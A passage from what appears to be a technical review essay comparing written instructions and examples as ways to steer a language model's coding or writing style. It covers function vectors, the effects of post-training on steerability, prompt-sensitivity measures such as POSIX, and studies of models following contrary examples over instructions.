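Adding both vectors at once usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, except for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. This could mean that instructions and examples carry different information, or that the larger addition pushed the model harder towards the task. To check, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. For some models and tests this worked about as well as adding both, so at least part of the benefit comes from a stronger push, but they did not measure how much.

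The experiment offers only limited support for combining instructions and examples. Its tasks tested short mappings from one word or phrase to another rather than style, and the scores depended on the first token of the answer. A preference for terse code affects hundreds of tokens and has no single correct first token. The experiment also left out a few classification tasks that would have been among the most relevant to style, because short instructions, unlike examples, did not make the expected answer format clear.

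### What post-training changes

Post-training made instruction vectors much more effective, while example vectors already worked well in base models. Davidson and colleagues looked at each stage of training in OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. Instruction tuning and the preference tuning after it both improved the instruction vectors, but a final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference.

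They also took instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models. This brought three base models close to the accuracy that the vectors produced in the post-trained versions, but the Llama-3.2 models did not improve or got slightly worse. Some base models can evidently do a task when given the right signal but are poor at deriving it from an instruction.

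Post-training seems to have less effect on how a model processes examples. Instructions and examples shared the same number of top heads before and after post-training, and Gao and Gao found that the heads that retrieve labels in a base model still do so after instruction tuning. But how strongly examples affect the output can still change. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, and found that instruction tuning made the models better at learning new labels but also more likely to stick to familiar ones. The smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". When the examples had swapped labels, however, no Flan-PaLM model followed them more often than chance, while PaLM's accuracy measured against the normal labels fell as low as 31%.

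Post-training doesn't have to produce this attachment. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) fine-tuned models to treat labels as arbitrary symbols, which restored their ability to follow swapped labels.

#### Steering with descriptions and examples together

Following a personal style requires in-context steerability. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured how post-training affects this ability on more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, such as predicting one person's survey answers or writing poems in a particular form. Each prompt described the task and then gave examples. The study compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. It tried three prompt formats and kept the best result, to avoid penalising the post-trained versions for an unfamiliar layout.

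One measure was accuracy on tasks with a fixed set of answers. The other was loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next output:

loss = −log P(next output | description, earlier examples)

A lower loss is better. Each comparison in the table is one model on one task.

| Measure | Worse after post-training | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, fixed answers | 35 | 33 | 7 |
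| Loss, fixed answers | 61 | 11 | 3 |
| Loss, free text | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy, general ability tests | 2 | 13 | 8 |

Post-training often made the models harder to steer but did not generally hurt their use of examples on tests with one right answer. Sorensen and colleagues give totals of 76 and 24 for the two accuracy rows, each one higher than the sum of the counts, but this discrepancy is too small to affect the pattern.

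The size of the damage from post-training depends on the measure. On one set of survey answers, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The probability it typically gave to the person's real answer fell from about 22% to less than 2%, because it put too little probability on answers other than its first guess. Llama's loss on the same task rose only from 1.57 to 1.76.

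The small change in accuracy may be the better guide for a developer who wants one function, while overconfidence matters more to someone who wants many varied texts in the same style. Both measure how well a model predicts existing outputs, so neither directly tests whether its own writing would match a requested style. Every scored prediction followed both a description and at least one example, so the results do not show which of them lost influence.

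#### Steering with descriptions alone

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested descriptions without examples. They used questions about everyday decisions in which two opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different reasonable choices. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one value, then asked the models to answer according to a description of either value.

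All three models were highly steerable at first. As training went on, they increasingly chose the favoured side even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other, including on topics absent from the training. By the end, steerability in Llama-3.1 was near zero. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the descriptions of both sides, each given in turn, so a model that always chose the favoured side would obey half of the requests and still score zero. When the models answered in their own words, steerability declined later in training, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

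In most failures, the model could also no longer recognise which answer matched the description. The researchers therefore gave Llama extra training in matching answers to descriptions, without asking it to adopt a view. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the model largely kept its trained default. The extra training questions resembled the steering requests, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a similar task.

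The experiment shows that post-training can weaken the effect of descriptions. It does not show that ordinary post-training makes a model disregard a request for short code, because it tested values rather than coding style and trained on only one side of a disagreement, which is more extreme than the mixed post-training of a commercial model. Post-training can also weaken the effect of examples used on their own, as the swapped labels showed. None of these experiments compares the two effects on the same task, so they do not establish whether post-training favours instructions over examples for controlling style.

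### Do instructions last because they act as rules?

Code grows more slowly under an instruction, according to Bohr, because the model keeps applying explicit rules. Bohr infers this explanation from code length, and none of the work on function vectors confirms it.

Davidson and colleagues recorded activity at the end of a prompt, just before the model began a short answer. They did not check whether the signal from an instruction was still present hundreds of tokens later or after a second request. Instructions and examples could use different heads and still produce signals that last equally long. The wider spread of heads for instructions doesn't show that their signal lasts longer either, since a signal from widely spread heads can still fade.

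Each time a model writes a token, its attention heads can draw on any earlier text still in the input, whether a rule or a sample function, so the basic design of these models does not favour instructions. If the instruction has more influence than the example on a later turn, the reason must be either how training taught the model to use instructions or the program the model wrote earlier in response to it.

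Researchers could test Bohr's explanation directly by extracting one function vector from a style instruction and another from examples that shorten first drafts by the same amount. They could then measure both signals while the model revises a program, and remove each in turn. The model's internal activity would support the explanation if the instruction's signal stayed strong while the examples' signal faded, and if removing the instruction's signal made the code grow faster.

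## Which is less sensitive to how the prompt is worded?

Bohr's review of earlier research states that examples often have "more stable effects than comparable verbal instructions", but the works it cites for this claim give it little support. If the claim is true and means lower prompt sensitivity (less change in the output when only the wording changes), a developer who is unsure how to phrase a preference would do better to paste in samples. Later studies have mostly tested a different claim, that adding an example to a prompt makes its wording matter less. This is usually true, at least for multiple-choice questions.

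### The sources behind the claim

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021), one of three works Bohr cites, tested how well nine models, including four sizes of GPT-3, completed facts such as Dante's birthplace. It tried up to 16 wordings for each type of fact, always with five examples in the prompt. The worst wordings did far worse than the average one, so wording still mattered even with examples. Because every prompt had examples, the test cannot show whether examples are less sensitive to wording than instructions.

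The examples were also unreliable for choosing a wording. Perez and colleagues scored each wording by how well the model predicted each example when given the other four. This method closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, it picked the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

The random-label experiment by Min and colleagues supports the view that examples convey format. It did not test instructions, so it does not support the claim that examples convey format more reliably than instructions do.

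The third, *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), is a survey which warns that a small edit to an instruction, such as a paraphrase, can change performance greatly. Its summary of recommendations also warns that the choice of examples matters a lot and that their order needs care, but it does not rank the risk from examples against the risk from instructions.

Bohr's experiment could not determine whether instructions or examples are less sensitive to wording, because it used only one instruction and one pair of samples. Bohr cites research showing that results from a single prompt are brittle, but addressed this by varying the random seed (ten seeds, four runs each) rather than the wording. The variation between runs therefore doesn't show how rewording would affect the results.

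### How to put a number on it

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index based on probabilities. Take N prompts with the same meaning, x₁ to x_N, and let yⱼ be the model's reply to xⱼ, with a length of Lⱼ tokens. The sensitivity for this set of prompts is

ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) × |log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) )|

Each term measures how much the probability of a reply changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. The POSIX score averages ψ over many sets of prompts.

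Suppose the two prompts are "Use as little code as the job allows" and "Write the shortest code that does the job". With invented log-probabilities, the calculation runs as follows:

| Reply | Tokens | Log-probability after its own prompt | After the other prompt | Difference per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 40 | −10 | −18 | 8 / 40 = 0.2 |
| y₂ | 50 | −12 | −27 | 15 / 50 = 0.3 |

Here N(N − 1) is 2, so ψ = (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25. Because ψ is an average per token, a small value can reflect a large difference over a whole reply. With natural logarithms, the difference of 8 means that the other prompt makes the whole first reply about 3,000 times less likely.

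The index does not measure whether a reply is correct, which makes it more suitable for style than a measure based on accuracy. But it also rises when two replies make the same point in different words, which may not matter to the user. A low score also does not show that the user has control, because a model that keeps writing docstrings however the user words a ban on them is insensitive to wording too.

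### What one example changed in 2024

Chatterjee and colleagues made 20 variants of each prompt by adding spelling errors, 20 by changing the template (the layout and separators around the question) and 20 by paraphrasing. They then added up to three examples to prompts from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table gives the POSIX scores for the four models in this test, all with about 7 billion parameters.

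| Model | Templates: no example | One | Three | Paraphrases: no example | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 1.120 | 0.513 | 0.554 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.809 | 0.357 | 0.249 | 0.135 | 0.064 | 0.068 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.222 | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0.108 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.464 | 1.387 | 1.101 | 0.126 | 0.085 | 0.086 |

One example cut sensitivity to paraphrases by between a third and nearly four fifths, and further examples did not reduce it further. Sensitivity to templates fell by more than half in three of the models but by only 5% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In the two post-trained models, template sensitivity kept falling somewhat as the number of examples rose.

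The task may explain why a single example reduced the variation so much. The models generated only five tokens per question, so much of the variation could come from whether a reply began with a letter, the text of an option or a phrase such as "The answer is". One example shows which form to use. This would fit the finding by Long and colleagues that examples mainly make answers usable. An example might also help a model follow a naming rule or a file format consistently, but short code has no single form that one example could show.

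The results without examples are also less reassuring for open-ended requests, which are closer to questions of style. For these requests, paraphrases usually caused more variation than templates or spelling errors, and the post-trained version of every model was more sensitive to paraphrases than the base version. Llama-2-7b scored 0.252 on the index, and its chat version scored 0.660. Part of this difference may come from the index itself. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-trained models can put very little probability on anything but their first choice. A harmless change of words could therefore produce a large ratio. Chatterjee and colleagues did not test these requests with examples.

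Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, measured sensitivity by results instead of probabilities. For each question, they took every pair of prompts and averaged the difference in score:

S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / (number of pairs)

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 9 of 12 prompts lead to the correct answer, 27 of the 66 pairs disagree, so S is 0.41. A model that gave 12 different wrong answers would score 0. POSIX does not have this weakness.

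One study tested four Qwen1.5 models, with 7 to 110 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions with zero, one, three, five and seven examples. Sensitivity to wording fell for all four models, most sharply with the first example. The larger models gained more from further examples, so one example is not always enough.

Some of the 12 prompts used by Zhuo and colleagues were not paraphrases, because they gave the model a role, offered emotional encouragement or specified the output. A change in the answer could therefore be a reasonable response to a different request. In a separate test, in which another model judged open-ended replies, the researchers found more sensitivity in coding and creative tasks than in questions about established knowledge. That test measured the quality of the replies, not their style, and did not examine the effect of adding examples.

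### The 2026 study of interactions

A model can give the same answer to two prompts for different internal reasons. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences by measuring how groups of words jointly affect the model's score for the correct answer, v = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability.

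Their illustration is the sentence "He is a green hand", in which the last two words together mean a beginner. To isolate the joint effect, they mask words with a placeholder and compare the scores:

I = v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

If these scores were 3.0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the interaction would be 2.2. Larger groups need more terms, with alternating signs. The interactions add up exactly to the model's score. The number of groups doubles with each added word, so the method takes a lot of computation for long prompts.

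The researchers then gave the model the same question in two templates and compared each important interaction. If its strength is a in one template and b in the other, the change is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2)

The score is 0 when an effect does not change and 2 whenever it reverses direction. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.6242 to 0.6076, which scores about 0.03. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, which scores 2.

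The 50 open models had average scores between 1.27 and 1.75 across questions and templates, although the templates differed only in details such as "Answers:" and "ANSWERS::". These scores make the models seem more erratic than a user would notice, because a reversal scores 2 even when the effect is close to zero in one of the templates, and 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. The scores are still somewhat related to visible behaviour, since models with lower scores also gave more consistent answers.

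Qin and colleagues tested the effect of examples on the pair of templates that had caused the most sensitivity without examples. Adding one to three examples lowered the sensitivity score for every model they tested, and for most models the first example again produced the largest drop. The examples mainly stabilized interactions among a few words and had much less effect on interactions among many words.

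The first drop, from zero examples to one, may also have another cause. The printed prompts with examples include an instruction to choose the single best answer and reply with only its letter, and the prompts without examples don't. Either the example or the instruction could have made the model less sensitive to wording. Only the smaller changes from one to three examples avoid this problem.

Qin and colleagues repeated the study on open-ended requests, mainly with Llama-2 models, and changed the wording instead of the template. One request to "identify" characters who are "bald or balding" became a request to "select" those "losing their hair or bald". Examples again reduced sensitivity. This result is the most relevant to instructions, but it concerns the model's internal scoring of an answer, not how the answer is written.

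In the study, almost all the post-trained models had more stable interactions than their base versions, whereas POSIX found the opposite for paraphrased open-ended requests. A statement that one model or prompt is "less sensitive" therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

### Adding an example is not replacing an instruction

These experiments compare a prompt without examples to the same prompt with examples added. Testing Bohr's claim requires comparing a prompt with only an instruction to a prompt with only examples. The second prompt has no instruction to reword, so by definition it isn't sensitive to the wording of instructions. A fair test would paraphrase the instruction in the first prompt and replace the examples in the second with different samples in the same style.

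Adding an instruction can also make a model's answers more stable. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, changed words in the text to be classified, not in the prompt around it, and checked how often the model's answer stayed the same. Answers changed less often when the prompt included an instruction than when it only paired texts with answers. Perhaps anything that makes the task clearer, whether an instruction or an example, reduces sensitivity.

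Examples can also reduce sensitivity to wording by weakening the instruction's effect on the model. This does no harm in a multiple-choice question, where the example and the instruction specify the same task, but it could when the prompt is meant to control style, because a sample that breaks the written rule might make the output consistently wrong.

Two 2026 papers, *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* and *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, describe nearly identical experiments that show how this might work. In both, the model Qwen3-235B received between 1 and 50 examples of three-digit addition, some with misleading symbols. When every example had a multiplication sign but gave the sum as its answer, the model was at first very sensitive to the sign, but became less so as more examples made the real task clear. When the wrong sign varied from one example to the next, the model remained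 sensitive to it, and according to *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* became even more so. The experiments are so alike that they are best counted as one piece of evidence. They suggest that examples reduce the influence of wording only when the examples are consistent with one another.

### Examples bring instability of their own

A prompt with examples can vary in which examples it contains, how many there are and what order they come in. A developer who picks five examples from a folder of 20 functions has 15,504 possible sets, and each set can be arranged in 120 orders.

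By 2021, researchers knew that the order of the examples in a prompt could change results considerably. Perez and colleagues cite several studies that found this. They averaged their own results over all 120 orders of their five examples so that order would not distort their comparison of wordings. Chatterjee and colleagues also cite several papers showing that outputs depend heavily on which examples are chosen and how they are ordered. Most of that research used older models, so the size of the effect may differ now.

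The studies in which examples reduced sensitivity mostly held the choice of examples constant. Zhuo and colleagues used the same first examples in every condition to limit the effect of selection, and the printed prompts from Qin and colleagues use the same three questions throughout. This is sensible for studying wording, but it leaves out the main way a prompt made of examples can vary. A developer who picks two functions from a project as examples is choosing one pair out of many and doesn't know how typical that pair is.

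Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for the opposites of the same set of words, using five wordings of the instruction and prompts with different numbers of examples. Accuracy differed by up to a factor of four across the prompts. That figure covers both kinds of prompt together, so it does not show which kind varied more.

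Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. Some attention heads produce signals that translate into words describing the task, such as "opposite" or "reverse". On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. Davidson and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt rely on mostly different heads, but the studies selected heads in different ways, so the results may not conflict. Yang and colleagues used a fairly loose criterion, counting a head if at least one of its top ten words matched a list of task words on at least 10% of the prompts.

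Prompts that led to correct answers activated these heads more strongly than prompts that failed. Adding examples tended to activate more heads, or the same heads more strongly, which may be why it often helps. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal in failed prompts, some began to work. Ambiguous examples could activate a competing task, such as naming the country a product comes from when the user wanted its maker.

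On this account, neither method is inherently more stable. A vague instruction and an ambiguous set of examples can both fail because the signal for the intended task is too weak. But the evidence comes mainly from tasks with one-word answers, and a preference for short functions may not have a comparable signal.

### A direct test for style

A fair experiment would start with a target style, such as a few files that a team considers well written. Twenty developers could each study the files, write an instruction describing the style, and separately choose two functions to illustrate it. The model would then write the same programs from each instruction and from each pair of functions, several times per prompt. Both sets of prompts would reflect how much real users differ, so nobody would have to decide whether a given paraphrase is as large a change as a given swap of examples. Running each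 pair in both orders would measure the effect of order separately.

The analysis would have to separate the effect of the prompt from ordinary variation between runs. If each prompt gets r runs, an estimate of the variance due to the prompt is

variance due to prompt = variance of the prompt averages − (variance between runs / r)

Suppose the average program length has a standard deviation of 120 tokens both across the 20 instructions and across the 20 pairs of samples. If each prompt is run ten times and the runs vary as much as Bohr measured, the standard deviation due to the prompt would be about 111 tokens for instructions and 106 for examples. By this measure alone, the two methods would look about equally stable.

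A similar spread matters more when a method saves fewer tokens. A spread of 111 tokens would be 8% of the 1,447 tokens that Bohr's instruction saved, while a spread of 106 would be 20% of the 524 that the examples saved. A developer using examples would then be much less sure of getting most of the expected reduction, so the experiment should report both the spread and the average effect.

None of the studies above made this comparison using a measure of style, but two earlier results each cover part of it. Zhu and colleagues' instruction to limit unnecessary edits still worked after rewording, whereas Wang, Tripto and colleagues' imitations of writers scored lower on attribution when the samples shared the new text's topic. These results don't support the idea that examples are the steadier choice for style, but they come from different tasks and models, and changing the topic alters a prompt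 more than paraphrasing does.

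## Which does the model follow when instructions and examples disagree?

Whether a model follows the instruction or the examples depends mainly on the model and on how many examples contradict the instruction. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested 13 models by giving them an instruction and then a series of replies that broke it. When the models had to write full responses, a single contrary reply was enough to override the instruction in only one model. With more contrary replies, every model eventually followed the instruction half the time or less, some after two or three replies and one only after 43.

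### How a trial works

Suppose a user asks for a casual style with emoji in every answer and, in the same message, asks what the capital of France is. The researchers insert a prewritten answer in formal academic prose in place of the model's reply. The user then asks how many planets are in the solar system, and the researchers insert another formal answer. After a set number of these exchanges, the user asks who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, and this time the model writes its own answer. Another model judges the style, scoring a casual answer 1 and a formal one 0. Answers that fit neither description do not count.

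Camassa and Shiller tested 12 conversation lengths, from 1 to 50 contrary replies, with 35 sets of questions at each length and the temperature at 0. In five of the 13 main conditions, the model had to give the same short answer to every question, such as "USA" after a run of "EU" replies. The other eight called for full responses and covered four pairs, each in both directions: casual or formal style, JavaScript or Python, translation into Russian or French, and expressing a liking or dislike for being helpful.

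The examples here take the form of the model's own earlier replies, whereas Bohr's samples were labelled "Good code example". The results therefore apply most directly to long conversations and to few-shot prompts written as past exchanges. A model might give a labelled sample more or less weight than its own past replies.

### How many contrary replies it takes

On average, the models followed the instruction in 27% of trials with fixed answers and 43% of trials with full responses. The table shows nine of the 13 models. The tipping point is the smallest number of contrary replies at which a model followed the instruction half the time or less.

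| Model | Fixed answers: average | Tipping point | Full responses: average | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | None up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
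| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |

The averages depend on which conversation lengths the researchers chose. Half of the 12 lengths have eight contrary replies or fewer, so short conversations strongly affect the averages. The tipping points are easier to apply. For full responses, three of the 13 models had reached their tipping points after three contrary replies, seven after six and twelve after 22. If examples in a prompt work the same way, most of these models would still follow a rule more often than not after two or three examples that break it.

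GPT-5.2 has the latest tipping point for full responses but a lower average than Claude Opus 4.6. The rate at which it followed the instruction must have stayed not far above 50% over much of the range, rather than starting near 100% and then dropping sharply. It followed a request to express a liking for helpfulness 48 percentage points more often than a request to express a dislike of it. OpenAI ranks a user's instruction above the model's previous messages, so GPT-5.2's average of 57% is well short of the intended behaviour.

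Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text says six models were still above 50% after three contrary fixed answers, but the table of tipping points implies only four. GPT-5.2 without reasoning averages 10% on fixed answers in one table and 17% in another, with tipping points of 1 and 2 respectively. The 17% average and tipping point of 2 match the model's results in a separate classification test, so the two sets of results may have been mixed up. These inconsistencies don't affect the averages for full responses, which are more relevant to style.

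General ability is a poor guide to which models keep following the instruction when the examples contradict it. For fixed answers, neither a test of instruction following (IFBench) nor one of graduate-level science (GPQA) correlated significantly with the results. For full responses, the correlation was 0.55 for IFBench and 0.35 for GPQA. The IFBench correlation would account for about 30% of the variation between models, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052), and the GPQA correlation could easily be chance.

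### Persona and programming language

Camassa and Shiller present the results for persona and programming language in charts, without printed values, but the averages put limits on them. Four of the eight full-response conditions concern persona or programming language. If the other four had all scored 100%, these four would need to average at least

2 × overall average − 100

which comes to 40% for Llama 3.3 and 34% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the other four had all scored zero, the four style conditions could average at most twice the overall figure, or 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8% for Hermes-4. So at least some of the large differences between models extend to style.

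The persona test is closer to style as defined here, because a casual answer and a formal one can contain the same facts, whereas switching from Python to JavaScript changes what the user can run. Neither test covers the features Bohr measured, such as length, docstrings and checks. A preference about those may be easier to override because a reader notices it less.

### What helps an instruction hold

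Reasoning before the answer made the largest difference, although Camassa and Shiller compared only two models with and without it. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 went from 57% to 92% on full responses, which implies at least 84% on the four style conditions. Hermes-4 went from 4% to 60%. The text reports a tipping point of 43 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, but two tables list that number for the version without reasoning, and one of them shows that the reasoning version never tipped. The paper also lists the reasoning version's average on fixed answers as 64%, 65% and 53% in different places.

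Reasoning can also lead a model to follow the examples. After an instruction to translate into Russian and 43 replies in French, Hermes-4 wrote in its reasoning that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction and wanted French, which a person might also conclude. In another trace, its reasoning settled on "USA", but it then answered "EU". The researchers picked these traces as illustrations, so they do not show how common either failure is.

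Results from tests without reasoning may now overstate the problem. According to Anthropic, reasoning is always on in its newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, but these models can still answer easy requests directly, which might include a simple request for a function.

Eleven of the 13 models resisted the examples better with full responses than with fixed answers. To find out why, Camassa and Shiller ran two more tests on three models. In one, the model had to classify each question as science or humanities in one word, after earlier replies that all read "economics". This task requires attention to the question but produces repetitive output. In the other, the model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals after earlier replies about geography, or the reverse, so the output varied but did not depend on the question.

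| Test | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Short texts, two directions | 40% and 42% | 79% and 94% | 51% and 73% |

They conclude that models follow the instruction more reliably when the example outputs vary. The results for Gemma and GPT-5.2 fit that conclusion, but Llama 3.3 did much worse with the short, varied texts, and both Llama models did worse with full responses in the main experiment. The short texts were also longer than the one-word answers, so length could be part of the explanation. If repetition does matter, a header comment that appears word for word in every code sample would be harder to override with an instruction than a habit that takes a different form each time.

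The content of an instruction affected whether some models followed it. With fixed answers, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when the required sentence suited its training, such as "The earth is round", and 6% of the time when it went against that training. With full responses, the difference between these two conditions ranged from 48 points in one direction (GPT-5.2) to 51 in the other (Kimi K2). The results therefore give no general pattern to apply to style, such as whether a ban on docstrings is easier to undo than a request for them.

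Telling the model about the contrary replies helped in most cases. In a smaller test with the "USA" instruction, one version of the prompt explained that some answers had been written in advance and that later ones would not be. Gemma-3 12B rose from 14% to 54%, and four other models also improved, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute that fall to noise, but 48 points is too large a drop to be noise with 15 runs at each of several conversation lengths. The explanation may have drawn this model's attention to replies it had been ignoring.

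Asking a model in advance whether it will follow the instruction or the examples is unreliable. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of the fixed-answer trials but did so in 93%. Asking also changed the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed the instruction 41% of the time normally but 14% after making a prediction.

### Is it the examples or the distance?

Each added reply also pushes the instruction further from the final question, so the decline could come from the contrary examples, the distance, or both.

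Recency alone doesn't explain whether the model follows the instruction or the examples. The latest contrary reply comes right before the final question whether there are 1 or 50 of them, yet on full responses Llama 3.1 70B followed the instruction every time after one contrary reply and almost never after 50.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, measured how much coming later helps a written instruction when it conflicts with another. Some of their scenarios are about style, such as whether to name fields in camelCase or snake_case. They tested 14 open models and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. When the two instructions were in separate messages, the later one won 69% to 89% of the time in Qwen 3 models, 60% to 81% in Qwen 3.5 and 51% to 58% in OpenAI's gpt-oss. When both were in the same message, the first one won 72% to 95% of the time.

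A later message can thus strongly outweigh an earlier one, at least in Qwen. But the two Qwen 3 models that Camassa and Shiller tested kept following the instruction in most full responses until there were six contrary replies. If one reply that broke a rule influenced the models as much as a later instruction to break it, they should have stopped following the rule after the first such reply. These models are larger than the Qwen 3 models in the other study and had different tasks, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that a contrary example has less influence than a contrary instruction, and that examples override an instruction by accumulating.

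The effect of distance is easier to see in a conversation without planted contrary replies. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a single requirement about form or style in the first message, then asked 50 questions. Accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first answer and the last, and by no more than 12% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Five of these models were also tested in the experiment with contrary replies, where four of them had tipped toward the examples after four to six replies. A few contrary examples therefore seem to weaken an instruction more than 50 turns of ordinary conversation do.

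Even the 26% probably overstates the effect of distance, because once a model breaks the rule, its own reply stays in the conversation as a contrary example. However, the two studies used different requirements, and some of those in the experiment with contrary replies may have been easier to abandon. A cleaner test would give every conversation 50 earlier replies and vary only how many broke the rule.

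Another possible cause is that the user never objects. In every trial, the user asks for one thing, gets another and carries on, which a reader could reasonably take as acceptance. Hermes-4's reasoning about the French translations is consistent with this explanation. Adding a complaint after the first contrary reply would show how much the user's silence contributes.

### One sentence that reverses an instruction

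Sometimes a single example is enough. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another and then had it complete a sentence. In their illustration, the model is told to read "letter" as "mouse" and then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter" in the illustration) from 0% to 59% and cut that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

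They then added another sentence after the instruction, without explaining its purpose. Such a sentence barely changed the completion when there was no instruction, but when there was one, its effect depended on how it fit with the instruction.

| Instruction | Sentence placed after it | Effect on the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed |
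| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakened |

The sentence in the second row implies the opposite swap. In a version of the test with 56 pairs, where the instruction covered the rest of the conversation, a sentence like this lowered the probability of the word the instruction called for by 36 points and raised that of the ordinary word by 50. The sentence in the third row only uses the ordinary word for the ordinary thing, and it also reversed the preference.

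Repetition could explain both reversals, because models tend to repeat words they have just read, and each time the model moved towards the word in the added sentence. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. But repetition alone does not explain the last row, where the added sentence repeats the word that the instruction favours and that word's probability still fell.

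Naming in code closely parallels the third row. A developer might tell the model to call customers `client` and then paste in a function that still uses `customer`. The experiment gives some reason to expect that one such sample could lead the model back to `customer`, but it covers only one older model and only the next word. The experiment's instruction also contradicted what the model had learned about the two words involved, which may have made it unusually easy for an example to override.

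### When the examples contradict each other

Examples can also conflict with each other, and models do not always follow the majority. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four small models sums with an unknown symbol. If 3 ? 2 is 5 and 4 ? 5 is 9, the symbol stands for addition. The researchers then changed one example so that it followed another rule, as in 2 ? 6 = 12. In a second task, the models had to work out the meanings of invented words.

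One bad example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as many as 58. It still did some harm when the other seven examples were correct. When the bad example turned a right answer on the sums into a wrong one, the new answer followed the bad example's rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. The drop in accuracy also depended on the bad example's position in the list.

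Jiao and colleagues found signs of both rules in the models' middle layers, but a clear preference for an answer only in the last layers. Switching off a few attention heads improved accuracy by more than 10%. The models had evidently encoded the correct rule but then failed to select it.

The models in this experiment had up to 8 billion parameters and could infer the rule only from the examples. In a style prompt, a written instruction could identify which sample is the exception, but this experiment did not test that. Unlike a sum, which has one answer, code can also mix two styles. If one of eight sample functions is documented, a model might document every function, none, or only those that resemble the documented one.

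### When a prompt breaks its own rules

If a prompt forbids docstrings but one of its four sample functions has one, the best remedy is to delete that docstring. This removes the conflict, whereas stronger wording only makes the model more likely to follow the instruction. In its earlier guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic warned that they attend closely to examples and advised developers to make examples match the behaviour they want. If a program can check a rule, the developer can run that program on the samples before using them.

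Some contrary examples have to stay in the prompt, such as existing project code the model needs to read that follows an older style. The prompt can then list the features of that code the model should not copy. Anthropic recommends putting examples inside tags so that Claude can tell them from instructions, and the same tags could separate code to imitate from code included only for reference. The test in which models were warned about the prewritten replies suggests that a note about what not to copy usually helps, but the result for Llama 3.3 is a reason to try it first on the model in question.

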